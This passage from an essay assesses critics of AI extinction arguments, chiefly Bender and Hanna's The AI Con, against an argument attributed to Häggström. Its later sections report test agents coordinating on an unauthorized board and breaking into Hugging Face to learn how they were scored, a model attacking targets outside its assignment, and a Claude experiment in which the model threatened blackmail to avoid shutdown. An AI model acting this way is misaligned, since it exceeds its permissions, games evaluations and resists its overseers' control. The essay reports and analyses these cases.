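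| What Bender and Hanna write | Label | Premise it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers fear machines sentient enough to have their own preferences | No label (a description) | Describes (2), inaccurately |
| Alignment work assumes that AI development is inevitable | No label | None |
| AI has no precise definition | Concept objection | None by itself |
| No solid evidence shows that seventy years of research lead to such machines | Premise argument | (1b) |
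| Human values differ between groups and change over time | Concept objection | (2), which it supports |
| Longtermism comes from eugenics | Ideology claim | None |
| Longtermists ignore people who are suffering now | Value objection, distraction claim | None |
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Premise argument | None in particular |
| People who cared about humanity's future would work to cut carbon emissions | Motive claim, present harms | None |

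Both premise arguments qualify for the list only under a lenient standard. In each, Bender and Hanna say that evidence is missing, which is a reason to remain unconvinced, but they don't examine any evidence the other side has offered.

### A machine with a mind of its own

According to Bentham's Bulldog, the chapter opens by describing the feared scenario as machines becoming sentient and wanting different things from humanity. He correctly objects that doomers have said many times that AI doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. Häggström's premises are about what a machine can do and which goals it pursues, and they would be just as worrying if the machine felt nothing.

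More charitably, Bender and Hanna may use "sentient", which they put in quotation marks, to mean only that the machine acts on preferences of its own, which is close to premise (2). Chapter 1 contains evidence for and against this reading. On its second page they say that machines with minds of their own might kill everyone "intentionally or unintentionally", which allows for a machine that bears people no ill will. Two pages later they describe "artificial minds hell-bent on turning us into paper clips", although in the paperclip example the machine's goal is to make paperclips and people are merely in its way.

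The mistake matters because it makes the authors' expertise look more relevant than it is. As a linguist, Bender knows best the argument that there is no mind behind a chatbot's text. This would be a serious objection to premise (2) if the danger required a mind, but it doesn't. A reader can therefore accept everything Bender says about language and still worry about a mindless program that is very good at achieving its goals.

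### Definitions and evidence

Bender and Hanna call AI "a marketing term". They prefer to talk about automation, and they distinguish five kinds: making decisions, such as who gets bail; classifying things, such as faces; recommending films or products; transcribing and translating; and generating text and images. They point out that a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but nobody sells it as AI. When companies use one word for all of these systems, a chatbot that seems intelligent makes the bail software seem intelligent too.

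This is good advice for a hospital or a court deciding what to buy. In a book review in *CBR*, Pirli (2026), a doctoral student in English, remarks that a polemic would fail if it couldn't define its target, and Bender and Hanna define theirs with the five kinds. But the extinction argument can be made without the word "AI", since Häggström could write "machine" throughout.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that things can exist without a precise definition. People know things even though philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, and a murderer can't escape conviction by pointing out that nobody has perfectly defined murder. This logic is sound, but his own definition of AI, a computer that does cognitive tasks like those humans do, is less successful because a calculator fits it. Bender and Hanna had already used the calculator example to show that the label "AI" depends on how companies sell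 a product.

In their summary, Bender and Hanna call AGI poorly defined and then describe the basic idea as a system that equals or beats people at many different tasks. This definition is loose, but it is clear enough for a reader to ask whether such a system might be dangerous.

The chapter's most relevant claim is the one about evidence, because it bears directly on (1b), the premise that people could build such a machine fairly soon. The point about definitions strengthens it, since nobody can show progress towards a goal that nobody has defined. A defender of the extinction argument would have to name abilities that matter for taking power and show that machines are getting better at them.

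Chapter 1 contains some history that could have supported the claim. Until the 2010s the field was in an "AI winter", with little money or prestige. Then deep learning, a method of finding patterns in large amounts of data, became practical. Bender and Hanna attribute this mostly to cheaper chips and the mass of data on the web, and say it took no "magic or quantum leap in technology". Attendance at one research conference grew from 1,354 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019. Bender and Hanna's account undercuts the idea that researchers discovered the secret of thought, but it doesn't suggest that progress is about to stop. If chips and data drove progress, it can continue for as long as companies can pay for more of both.

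Bentham's Bulldog adds a technical point that Bender and Hanna needed to answer. When they call ChatGPT souped-up autocomplete, they consider only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for results such as a correct answer or a program that runs. A model trained this way falls outside the limits that Bender and Koller set for their argument in 2020.

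### Does alignment assume that AI is inevitable?

As quoted by Bentham's Bulldog, Bender and Hanna object to alignment work because it assumes that AI development is inevitable, an assumption they reject. They say that what companies now sell as AI neither works for most people in the world nor helps them, that AI has no clear definition, that no solid evidence shows research is on the way to it, and that mass automation is undesirable. The claims that AI is unhelpful or undesirable are reasons not to want it, but only the lack of evidence bears on whether such machines will arrive.

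The objection seems to be that alignment work is misguided because it makes sense only if somebody is going to build advanced AI whatever happens, and nobody has to build it. It is plausible that nobody has to, but the work makes sense as long as somebody might. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is likewise worth having a plan for new bioweapons even if nobody is certain to develop them.

A better objection is that if a company can say its researchers are working on alignment, building a dangerous machine may look responsible, and the public may stop asking whether anyone should build it. Häggström himself concedes that the heads of the leading companies endorse safety and race ahead anyway. But showing that alignment research has this effect would take evidence about funding and public opinion. The objection also makes sense only to someone who thinks the machine could be dangerous.

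None of this is a reason to doubt a premise. Premise (1b) is that people *could* build the machine fairly soon, and Häggström's conclusion is about what they would risk if they did. A society that decides not to build it has taken his conclusion seriously. Many people in AI safety want something like that, as the pause letter showed. In their summary, Bender and Hanna recommend regulation, labour contracts and refusing to use AI systems, and a person who feared extinction could support all three.

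Recent events support the book's claim that AI development isn't inevitable. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reports that OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. So companies can stop, at least for a while. But OpenAI stopped because of the kind of problem that alignment researchers work on.

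Bender and Hanna have a second complaint about alignment, which Bentham's Bulldog doesn't mention. In a passage on Goodreads, they ask whose values the machine is supposed to follow. The Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar AI Principles call for systems compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, but people disagree about rights and freedoms, and their views change. Nobody has a complete answer to this problem. It also makes premise (2) more plausible, because builders are less likely to give a machine goals that fit human values if people can't say what those values are.

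### How much evidence is extraordinary?

The principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, has a precise form in probability theory. A person starts with some odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by how much likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose she gives the claim one chance in 1,000, and the evidence is 100 times likelier if the claim is true. Her odds should rise from 1:999 to roughly 1:10, or a probability of about 9 percent. Someone who started at one chance in ten would end up at about 92 percent on the same evidence.

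The principle is correct, and the dispute is about how plausible the claim is to begin with. Bentham's Bulldog sees nothing extraordinary in it, because people are building very intelligent machines, they have strong incentives to make them useful, and it isn't strange that such machines might pose serious threats. Bender and Hanna could reply that people have predicted machine uprisings for a century and none has happened. The two sides compare AI with different things, and neither comparison is obviously right.

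Most people would consider the claim that "AI will kill everyone" extraordinary. Häggström claims only that there is a risk, which takes much less evidence to support. Bender and Hanna write that AI "is not going to kill us all", with no "probably". To hold that view, a reader would have to start from very low odds and then find nothing that raises them much. Bender and Hanna don't soften the sentence in the text below it, though it may just be a catchy heading.

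Price argues that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. This doesn't refute Sagan's principle, which is about what people should believe rather than what they should do. A person can think that extinction is very unlikely and still want somebody to work on preventing it. Bender and Hanna move from a claim about what to believe to advice about what to do without arguing for that step.

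### Longtermism and people who are suffering now

In their summary, Bender and Hanna say that fear of extinction is "predicated on a body of unseemly ideologies", including effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism, which are "eugenicist in their origins and implications". Bentham's Bulldog reports that the chapter's only evidence for longtermism's eugenic origins is that Julian Huxley, who coined the word transhumanism, was a eugenicist. Gebru and Torres had gathered far more material for this genealogy, but the genealogy is not evidence against any of the three premises. The premises don't depend on longtermism, so a person can fear extinction without holding any of these views.

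Bender and Hanna's moral objection, which deserves more attention, is that longtermists discount present harm for the sake of billions of trillions of future people. As Bentham's Bulldog quotes it, the chapter presents this discounting as one of the main arguments *for* longtermism, and he rightly says that it would be a consequence of the view. The summary above states it as a consequence, so the slip doesn't affect the substance. He also disputes the claim that longtermists ignore suffering in poor countries. By his figures, charities funded by effective altruists save about 50,000 lives a year, most of them in such countries. That is a good answer to the charge of ignoring suffering, but not to someone who thinks the money now spent on AI risk would have saved more lives.

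In a passage on Goodreads, Bender and Hanna go further, writing that doomers who warn of existential risk really mean a risk to well-off, white, Western, able-bodied people. Read literally, this is wrong, because an event that killed everyone would kill the poor as well. They may mean that some people have already lost everything to war, famine or drought, and that nobody called those events existential until well-off people felt threatened. That is a fair complaint about whose suffering gets attention, but it doesn't settle whether the threat is real this time.

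Bender and Hanna would rather discuss the danger of climate change. Walters (2025), in *The ouroboros of hype*, quotes a passage from chapter 6 in which they say that people who cared about humanity's future would be trying to cut carbon emissions, but that there is instead a rush to build larger models that use more energy. This argument gives reason to doubt the sincerity of company heads who warn about AI while building it, but little reason to doubt that of researchers who want the building to stop.

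Bender and Hanna are also less strict about evidence on climate change. If extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so does the claim in their heading that climate change might kill us all. To support it, they mention the world's likely failure to meet the Paris Agreement's target, carbon from data centres, chemicals leaking into the ground and respiratory illness from backup generators. These are serious harms, but none comes close to killing everybody. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next 100 years at about one in a thousand, and that includes outcomes short of extinction.

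### What the reviewers made of it

Bentham's Bulldog is right about the chapter's main weaknesses: Bender and Hanna bring sentience into an argument that doesn't need it, treat the lack of a definition as an obstacle to building something, and assume that alignment researchers think AI is inevitable. But he overstates his case when he says that their only objections to the claim that rogue AI poses an existential risk are the demand for extraordinary evidence and the complaint about defining intelligence. They also object that there is no solid evidence of a path to advanced AI, a statement he had quoted and answered a few paragraphs earlier.

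Some of his other charges are unfair. He says the book contradicts itself by calling AI useless and also saying that it replaces writers. Bender and Hanna explain that the tools work just well enough for employers to cut a career short, then rehire the worker at a fraction of the pay to fix the tools' mistakes. He also says they dismiss as racist the objection that human brains work by association too. The passage he quotes is about which groups people have excluded from the category of "human" and how people came to measure intelligence. Bender and Hanna don't answer the objection there, but they don't call it racist either. And he dislikes the book discrediting beliefs because of who holds them, yet he tells readers not to brush aside certain concerns because two Turing Award winners hold them.

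Many reviewers liked the book, and several found its treatment of doomers persuasive. In a 2025 netwars review, also titled *The AI Con*, the technology writer Wendy Grossman approves of how the book avoids both doomerism and boosterism as two sides of the same coin. She cites the paperclip machine and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as examples of "fake scenarios" meant to frighten people. But unlike HAL, the paperclip machine is a thought experiment, so calling it fake seems to miss its purpose.

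Scroll.in repeats the coin image and adds that hype is meant to distract people from AI's concrete effects. Walters reports the book's view that doomers "merely add to the hype" by exaggerating how important AI is. None of these reviewers mentions a reason to think the machines won't come or that their goals will be harmless. Wink (2026) comes closest in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"*, where he says the book holds that most of the cheers and fears depend on over-enthusiasm "that won't come to pass".

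That is a claim about (1b), and the image of boosters and doomers as two sides of one coin depends on it. Both expect AI to become very powerful, and if they are wrong about that, a critic can dismiss them together. If they are right, they still disagree about whether people survive, which is a large difference. The Kirkus review of *The AI Con* is worded more cautiously than the book. It begins by saying that the bots "probably aren't going to kill you".

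### The record since late 2024

Bender and Hanna finished writing in late 2024, and their remark that seventy years of research gave no solid evidence of a path to advanced AI was about the evidence available then. Later results can't show that the remark was careless, only whether a reader should still rely on it. Bender and Hanna seem not to have changed their minds, since they were still calling fears of AI-caused extinction "doomerism" on their podcast in May 2026.

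AI systems have improved enormously at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. The two scores come from different sets, because Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected 43. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale would have lowered scores, but they can't fully explain a score as low as 5 percent.

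Premise (1a) is about taking over the world, and long plans matter more for that than proofs do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a few months after Bender and Hanna finished writing, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

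Häggström answered people who think a text program is harmless by arguing that it could persuade humans to act for it. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing minds and were nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real money. This is a preprint, and persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading them to betray humanity.

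Other evidence favours the sceptics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This matters for (1b) because Häggström expects progress to speed up greatly once machines can do AI research as well as people.

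Test scores can still mislead, as Bender and her co-authors warned in 2021. The Decoder's undated *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an OpenAI audit that found leading models had seen some problems from a well-known coding test during training. The effect on real work is also smaller than the scores suggest. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. This result fits Bender and Hanna's picture of the workplace better than Bentham's Bulldog's.

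Forecasters still disagree about the timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. There are still respectable reasons to doubt that the danger is near, but "no solid evidence" is no longer one of them, because machines have improved quickly at several of the things (1a) is about.

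The most important evidence on premise (2), about the machine's goals, comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

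This looks a lot like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were apparently trying to do well in a test, and information about the scoring would help them do that. This didn't require sentience or a strange goal like maximizing paperclips. It also doesn't seem to be an isolated result. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

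The attack is still a long way from extinction. Breaking into one company is far easier than defeating people who know they are under attack, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them. The agents also didn't show a lasting goal of their own, which the graduate student at Daily Nous had said would be frightening. Hundreds of them acted together on a harmful intermediate goal that nobody had given them, but apparently for the sake of the test they had been set. Premise (2) requires a machine that would keep pursuing its own goals after the test was over.

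## Essays, interviews and podcasts by the same authors and their allies

Bender and Hanna finished their book before most of this evidence existed, but they have kept recording a podcast and talking to reporters. They and others who share their view also published essays throughout the period, some well before the pause letter.

These pieces deserve a more lenient reading than a paper or a book, because an op-ed may be only a thousand words long and a podcast guest can't stop to look things up. If a short piece contains no argument about the premises, that is only weak evidence that its author doesn't have one.

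Editors usually write headlines, so the labels below are based on what the authors themselves wrote or said. For example, Scientific American published Bender and Hanna's essay online in August 2023 under a headline that wasn't quite a distraction claim, but the February 2024 print headline, "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", plainly was.

### Torres against longtermism

In July 2021 Torres published *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs. It begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. Tallinn had told CNBC that climate change won't be an existential risk unless there is runaway warming. Torres thinks the deeper reason for this view is that Tallinn is a longtermist, but acknowledges that a cynic might point to his $900 million, since the very rich will suffer least from a hotter planet.

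Torres illustrates longtermist arithmetic with a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of extreme poverty and helping 0.00000000001 percent of the 10²³ people who, by Bostrom's calculation, could live if humanity colonized its supercluster of galaxies. That percentage comes to 10 billion people, so the longtermist helps them. Greaves and MacAskill similarly calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. Torres objects that this reasoning treats creating new people as morally equal to saving people who already exist.

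This is a proper ethical argument, and it works well against spending a fortune on a minuscule reduction in risk. But Torres also cites Ord's estimate that superintelligent machines have a 1-in-10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, without giving a reason to doubt it, and the argument doesn't work against a risk that large. A 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 800 million deaths on average, not counting people who haven't been born yet.

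Torres discusses superintelligence mainly in two paragraphs of the essay, mocking the hope that a friendly machine would fix all our other problems and calling it a literal *deus ex machina*. People who fear an unfriendly machine can agree with this criticism.

One of Torres's sources for the danger of longtermism is Häggström, who had worried about what political leaders might do if Bostrom's calculations persuaded them. Häggström takes the risk of extinction seriously and now complains about critics of AI safety, yet he earlier supplied one of those critics with an objection based on values. Torres is less fair to Bostrom, quoting him as saying that priorities "number one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk. In the original, Bostrom was explaining what utilitarianism implies.

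Torres's later pieces have the same target. *Against longtermism*, an essay published in Aeon in October 2021, calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres made a similar case in *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, a May 2023 interview with the editor of Current Affairs. Gebru wrote about effective altruism in Wired in November 2022, and later told the Truthdig audience that "the eugenics angle" of the AGI movement had interested her most. Both writers were warning about a movement, and the main label is "value objection" for Torres and "ideology claim" for Gebru.

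### 2023, after Hinton left Google

Several of the 2023 pieces reply to Geoffrey Hinton, who announced in early May that he was leaving his post as a vice president at Google. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown writes that Hinton left partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence.

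Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered on May 15 that people should recognize when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They pointed out that experts had been warning about the present risks of AI for many years. That is true, and it is reasonable to resent the press treating Hinton as the first person to raise the alarm. But calling his fear science fiction rejects it without giving an argument against it.

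Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, was angrier. Fast Company interviewed her that month and noted that Google had pushed her out in 2019, partly for organizing employees against a deal to build machine vision for military drones. In an extract that the Michael Dukakis Institute republished, she called Hinton's warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he hadn't shown up when Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were taking real risks. Hasnain reposted another exchange from the interview in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and Whittaker found it stunning that anyone would say this about harms that Black people, women and disabled people already suffer.

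Meredith Whittaker told Slate that AI is "basically statistical systems" that make predictions from data companies gathered through surveillance (quoted in Belshaw, *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*). This is a fair objection to calling the systems intelligent. To make it an argument against the claim that AI could cause human extinction, she would need to explain why a statistical system couldn't plan an attack or persuade people to help with one.

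Whittaker also compared the fear to a ghost story when the journalist Will Douglas Heaven asked experts why everyone was suddenly discussing extinction. Ghost stories are contagious, she said, in a remark that OODA Loop picked up. This debunking argument may well explain how the fear spread among people who had never read Bostrom. It is less convincing about Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades before he came to share the fear.

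In June the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and the AI Now Institute reposted their two reasons. The editors argue that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which benefits AI companies, and that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They do take one kind of AI catastrophe seriously, because they say a race to build AI weapons is already under way and makes catastrophic conflict more likely.

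Both of the editors' reasons concern the effects of talking about doomsday, and a true warning can have bad effects. Price and Connelly replied in July 2023 with *Nature and the Machines*. In the abstract, they accuse the journal of "a serious failure of judgement" because its editors never considered the consequences of being wrong. The editors could answer that the opposite mistake would also do harm, since they think talk of doomsday feeds an arms race. But to weigh the two mistakes, they would have to say how likely extinction is, and neither of their reasons helps with that.

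Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist who showed with Gebru that facial analysis software does much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Werd I/O's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* reproduces a passage from her 2023 book, *Unmasking AI*. She observes that police robots, self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians and false identification of suspects can already endanger lives, so a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to kill someone, and AI safety people would agree. She then says that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real".

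That doesn't follow, because danger depends on both how likely harm is and how many people it might affect. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Buolamwini could reply that the chance is far smaller still, or that nobody should use multiplication to compare real victims with imaginary ones. Either reply would support her view, but in this passage she relies on the word "real" and brings in sentience, which the extinction argument doesn't depend on.

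### The essay in Scientific American

Bender and Hanna's essay is the strongest of the 2023 pieces. About a dozen of the 36 sentences in the print version describe present harms, such as wage theft by software that manages workers, and about half a dozen are about hype, distraction or the companies' motives. But roughly four are relevant to premise (1b), that people could build a dangerous machine fairly soon.

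Bender and Hanna say that language models have no understanding of what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason". They also criticize the research that AI safety people rely on. OpenAI claimed in its reports on GPT-4 that its systems could solve problems that weren't in their training data. Bender and Hanna write that nobody can test this because OpenAI won't release the data or even describe it. They make a similar complaint about *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the Microsoft preprint that the Future of Life Institute cited in the pause letter, and conclude that doomers are building on "junk science".

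This is the good argument about weak evidence that the DAIR statement left out in March. If a question was in the training data, a correct answer may show only that the model has memorized it, and readers had to take OpenAI's word that this hadn't happened. But outside researchers can get around the secrecy by writing new problems after a company has finished training a model. Weak evidence that dangerous machines are near also doesn't show that they are far away, so it doesn't justify calling them a "fantasy", as Bender and Hanna do in the same paragraph.

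### Bender and Hanna since the book

By the autumn of 2025 Bender and Hanna were promoting *The AI Con*. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender criticizes "citations to the future", in which sellers admit that an AI tool has problems now but ask people to judge it by what it will do later. Nobody accepts a car's poor mileage because next year's model will do better. Buyers are right to judge a tool by what it does now, but people worried about extinction also have to consider what companies will build next. Even so, a long record of exaggerated promises should make them expect somewhat less of future AI.

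Bender and Hanna's podcast episode of May 4, 2026, contains more premise arguments than any of the 2023 pieces. They and Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, play clips from Senator Sanders's panel on extinction and respond to each one. Much of the hour is ridicule, and Bender says of superintelligence that "it's never gonna happen" without giving a reason. But the panellists argued for their view, which the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement doesn't do, so Bender and Hanna had arguments to answer.

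Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told the panel to visit a zoo and notice that the smartest species isn't in the cages. Hanna doubts that greater intelligence leads one species to dominate another, and says that humans seem to want to put animals in cages. This is a good answer to the zoo comparison, because intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to dominate. Supporters of the extinction argument therefore also need premise (2) and instrumental convergence. Bender adds that plenty of viruses and bacteria can kill us, but this example supports Tegmark's position better than hers, because they can do so without a mind or any malice.

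The AI researcher David Krueger told Sanders that companies want to build systems that can do everything people can do, for long periods and without oversight. Maréchal answers that her job involves mentoring people, negotiating, and working out what others already believe so that she can persuade them, and she doesn't think a machine can fully do any of it. This is a relevant reason to doubt (1b), since a machine would need to negotiate and persuade to take power. But AI systems soon beat champion debaters at persuasion in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, so at least part of her job may be less safe than she thinks.

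Krueger also said that progress had consistently exceeded expectations. Hanna responds by discussing SWE-bench, a test of programming skill on which the best score had risen from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent. She argues that such a score doesn't show that a system can do real programming work, and Bender adds that the test questions may have been in the training data. They were right about this test, as OpenAI's own audit had found. Their argument is the best in the episode, and much the same as the one Bender and her co-authors made about BERT in 2021.

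In the exchange most directly relevant to premise (2), Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI system learned that it was going to be shut down. The system found out from company emails that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Tegmark said this confirmed Omohundro's prediction that a machine with almost any goal will resist being switched off. Bender replied that Anthropic was writing "interactive fiction" with its model Claude, and that this produced a story of that kind.

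She has a point. The experimenters invented the company, the affair and the deadline, and a program trained on many stories may continue this one in the obvious way. But if somebody connects the program to a real email account, the executive receives the threat whether or not the program is telling a story. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later were also in a test, and the company they broke into was real. The fictional setup is a reason to doubt that Claude had a lasting wish to survive, but not a good reason to expect Claude to be harmless.

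Spoken remarks can also be loose. Maréchal claims an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the fear of extinction is "cuckoo", without citing anything. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) points out that more than 100 professors of AI had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. They could all be wrong, but a field in which that many professors disagree doesn't have an overwhelming consensus.

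| Date | Piece | Main claim | Dominant label | Closest thing to a premise argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Torres in Current Affairs | Longtermism could excuse atrocities | Value objection | Hoping that superintelligence will save us is magical thinking |
| May 2023 | Whittaker in Fast Company and Slate | Hinton's alarm distracts from what corporations do | Distraction claim | AI is only statistics |
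| May 2023 | Mittelstadt and Wachter, University of Oxford website | AI already does harm | Present harms | The fear is science fiction |
| June 2023 | Editorial in *Nature* | Doomsday talk helps companies and narrows the debate | Motive claim | Neither reason is about machines |
| August 2023 | Bender and Hanna in Scientific American | Regulators should look at real harms | Present harms | Nobody can test OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 |
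| 2023 | Buolamwini, *Unmasking AI* | Existing systems are the greater danger | Present harms | The systems people fear are hypothetical |
| Autumn 2025 | Bender and Hanna on KQED | Doomers and boosters spread the same hype | Hype claim | Companies ask to be judged by promises |
| May 2026 | Bender and Hanna's podcast | Sanders has fallen for nonsense | Bare denial | Test scores don't measure real work |

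### Do companies profit from the fear?

These pieces contain two claims about motives, which critics often treat as one. The first is that the heads of AI companies profit from talk of extinction. The second is that academics and campaigners who warn of extinction don't mean it. Either claim could be true without the other, and a chief executive can profit from a fear he sincerely feels.

The Wire Science explains how warnings of extinction might be profitable: "Doomsaying is great marketing." If AI could end the human species, the people building it must be doing something important. Businesses that don't buy it will worry about being left behind, and politicians will worry about losing to China. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that the companies' warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated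 claims of power" and distract from the labour the companies exploit and the environment they damage. Earlier that year, she told National Geographic that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

This is plausible, and company heads have an obvious interest in making their products sound powerful. But Bender and The Wire Science only explain how the warnings could make money, and don't show that this happened. Good evidence would be an investor who put in more money because of a warning, or an internal memo that planned one. Meta's spending is some evidence against the claim. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist in 2023, openly dismissed the danger, yet Meta spent enormous sums on AI, so a company evidently doesn't need the fear to justify the spending.

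OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also awkward for the marketing claim, because the company gave up a product launch over its safety tests. A critic could reply that withholding a model is the best advertisement of all. That may be true, but if releasing and withholding a model both count as marketing, it is hard to see what could count against the claim.

Even if the profit motive explains some warnings about extinction, it applies only to people who have something to sell. Bender and Hanna write in Scientific American that "hundreds of industry leaders" signed the statement on extinction, but that description leaves out the professors whom Brauner and Chan mention. Some of those professors have ties to companies, and many probably don't. A critic who wants to explain their signatures by profit would have to look at each professor individually.

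### Do the people who warn mean it?

The evidence that campaigners are insincere is weaker. In a 2021 essay for Current Affairs, Torres quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who had the impression that some effective altruists would "say whatever will achieve their goals" whether or not they believed it. Torres's example is a Centre for Effective Altruism employee who thought the movement should take climate change more seriously because it might otherwise lose credibility. But the same employee also wrote that existential risk was much more important, so any insincerity would have been about climate change.

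Other critics accept that the fear is sincere. Schneier on Security (2023), an essay published that October on the technologist Bruce Schneier's website, is hostile to "doomsaying" but says of the AI safety people that "they mean the words they use". It suggests a subtler motive, that Hinton and Bengio are deeply invested in the idea that there is no limit to what their creations can do. Pride could lead a scientist to overestimate how soon his machines will surpass people, but it is harder to see why it would lead him to announce that they might kill everyone.

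On the podcast, Maréchal goes further than Schneier's site and scolds her colleagues in Washington for keeping up the "polite fiction that nobody actually believes this stuff". She wants them to read about these beliefs and accept that people hold them. Her own claim about motives concerns progressives who ally themselves with effective altruists. She says the alliance looks more sensible than it is because effective altruists are pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. She gives no figures, though people could check the election spending.

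Money can also influence a field even when everyone in it is sincere. In Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023), a researcher who studied the AI safety community recalls a talk by Sam Bowman, a computer science professor on leave at Anthropic. Bowman said most people advocating AI safety came from communities built around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism. A growing number had no such ties, but the researcher points out that they still had to pass through institutions those communities had shaped.

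This is a better criticism than the charge of insincerity, and it matters to anyone who relies on the signatures, because people who learned about the risk from the same few institutions aren't independent witnesses. Hinton and Bengio are partial exceptions, since both had made their careers in AI long before they took up the subject.

The charge of insincerity is least convincing against people who gave up jobs to speak. Whittaker replies that Hinton did so late, when he risked little, and got "the glow of your penitence" in return. She is entitled to make the comparison, since she and Gebru both lost their jobs at Google, although TIME notes that Google says Gebru resigned. Hinton's departure is still evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence than theirs, because a 75-year-old who leaves a company risks less than they did.

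Hanna told KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people. Her example was AI 2027, a forecast with two endings, in one of which humanity dies. She said that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, "works at OpenAI". He had left the company in 2024 and had been prepared to lose his shares in it rather than promise not to criticize it, which makes her charge harder to sustain.

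## Critical texts of the same years that argue about the premises

Like Hanna and her allies, some other people who study AI's present harms doubt that it will end humanity. Some of them have argued about the premises at length, and their work shows what arguments could have appeared in the texts that AI safety writers complain about.

In 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon published a paper on the logic of the extinction argument. *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book for general readers by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has a chapter on whether advanced AI is an existential threat. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in April 2025 with a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, led two papers on what researchers mean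 by AGI, in 2024 and 2025.

### Two trade books with a chapter each

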